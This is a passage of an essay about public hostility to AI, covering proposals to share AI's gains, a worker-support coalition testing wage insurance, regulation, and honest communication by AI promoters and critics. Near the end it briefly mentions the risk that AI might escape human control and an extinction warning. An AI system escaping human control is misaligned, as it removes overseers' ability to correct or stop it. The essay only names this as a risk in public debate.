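The evidence on sharing AI's gains is mostly about what people say they want, as in Russell and colleagues' polling on data centres. Executives have made larger proposals. In April, OpenAI suggested a public fund that would give all Americans a share in AI's growth. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wants the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax, though he argued that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) presents such ideas as an alternative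 to the wealth taxes that populist politicians want, and people who think the economy is rigged may see them the same way.

A coalition of employers, state governors and foundations has raised more than $500 million, about half its goal, to help workers through the changes AI may bring. OpenAI and Anthropic are involved, and the work will start in Arkansas, Maryland, Utah and Connecticut, according to Slashdot's *Ex-Governors, Big Tech Launch Coalition To Help Workers 'Navigate the AI Economy'*. The coalition plans to test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. At $10,000 a person, $500 million would cover 50,000 people. That is enough for a good trial, but millions would need help if Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs came true. The trial could also measure whether people become friendlier to AI when they receive a share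 of the gains or protection from the losses, which is evidence the debate lacks.

Rules on AI are popular, but it is much less certain that they would reduce hostility. In the German telephone survey, people who found AI useful wanted legal requirements about as often as people who did not, which suggests that wanting rules is not simply a way of expressing dislike. If people got the rules they asked for, they might therefore worry less about what companies will do with AI without changing their opinion of it.

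For people who distrust AI companies, though, a rule offers more assurance than an advertisement because it still applies after the company changes its mind. The New Republic points out that nobody independent can hold Microsoft to its promises to communities. It also notes that OpenAI proposed stronger social protection while Brockman was funding campaigns against state regulation and the company was supporting an Illinois bill to shield it from liability for large-scale harms. A reader who knew this would have good reason to wait for a binding law.

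The evidence on giving people a choice about AI is indirect and comes mainly from customer service and emotional support. If people have a real choice, some will say no, as voters did in 40 places in November. Companies that offer a choice have to accept fewer data centres or fewer users, at least for a while. Altman's remark that the United States is "a giant country" with plenty of space suggests that he may be willing to build elsewhere.

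### Is it a communication problem?

When Altman says the industry explained itself badly, or Trump recommends public relations, they imply that the public would like AI if it understood AI properly. Scholars of science communication call this assumption the deficit model, because it attributes opposition to a lack of knowledge. The GM food industry made the same assumption about Europeans in the 1990s.

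Part of the objection to the deficit model is factual, because many critics of AI seem to understand their situation well. The Lordstown council knew how many permanent jobs it would get, and Americans who have heard more about data centres judge them more harshly. The Financial Times column similarly argues that the Luddites, English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, were behaving rationally, because ordinary workers took decades to gain from the industrial revolution. If a company talked such people out of their opposition, it would make their beliefs less accurate.

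The objection is also moral. If a company assumes its critics are wrong, it will look for whatever changes their minds and stop asking whether they have a point. Persuasion then becomes a way to avoid a negotiation over bills, jobs or safety that the public might win.

People can lack true information about benefits as well as risks. Most participants in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment had presumably never heard that AI could save energy in buildings. Someone who struggles with official forms and doesn't know that a chatbot could explain them misses out on useful help, and a campaigner who hid this to keep them hostile would treat them no better than a misleading advertiser would. Telling people about benefits is disrespectful only if the speaker hides the drawbacks or treats every remaining objection as ignorance.

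A useful test of a message about AI is whether the speaker would also share facts that push opinion the other way. Promoters of AI fail it when they quote total construction jobs but leave out the number of permanent ones, or give the average value users place on AI without the much lower median. They should separate what AI does now from what they hope it will do, such as cure cancer. They should also say who is paying for the message. Voters could not tell from Gober's advertisement that AI investors had an interest in his winning, and readers of Build American AI's posts cannot look up its donors.

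People who warn about AI have similar duties. When Evan Hubinger warned of extinction, he gave a probability and a time period, so others can dispute his estimate. The forecast of job losses in Blue Rose Research's example script was false, even if it might win votes. People who give warnings should also keep different dangers separate, because someone frightened by an account of lost jobs has learned nothing about whether AI might escape human control.

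In April a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a suspect who had written a manifesto about AI's threat to human existence. After the attack, 凤凰网 reported, Altman wrote that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern about the technology's enormous risks. Most people who fear that AI threatens human existence would never attack anyone. Those who speak for them don't have to soften a warning they believe, but honesty requires them to say what it justifies, and they can say plainly that attacking people does not make AI safer.

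Executives who build AI while warning about it should also tell the public why they are continuing, and explain any change in their forecasts. By June several AI leaders were playing down the job losses they had predicted. The conservative outlet TheBlaze suggested a commercial motive, since the young people they were frightening are their future customers. The executives can publish any new evidence about employment that changed their minds, but if they were responding to the polls, workers should give the new forecasts no more weight than the old ones.
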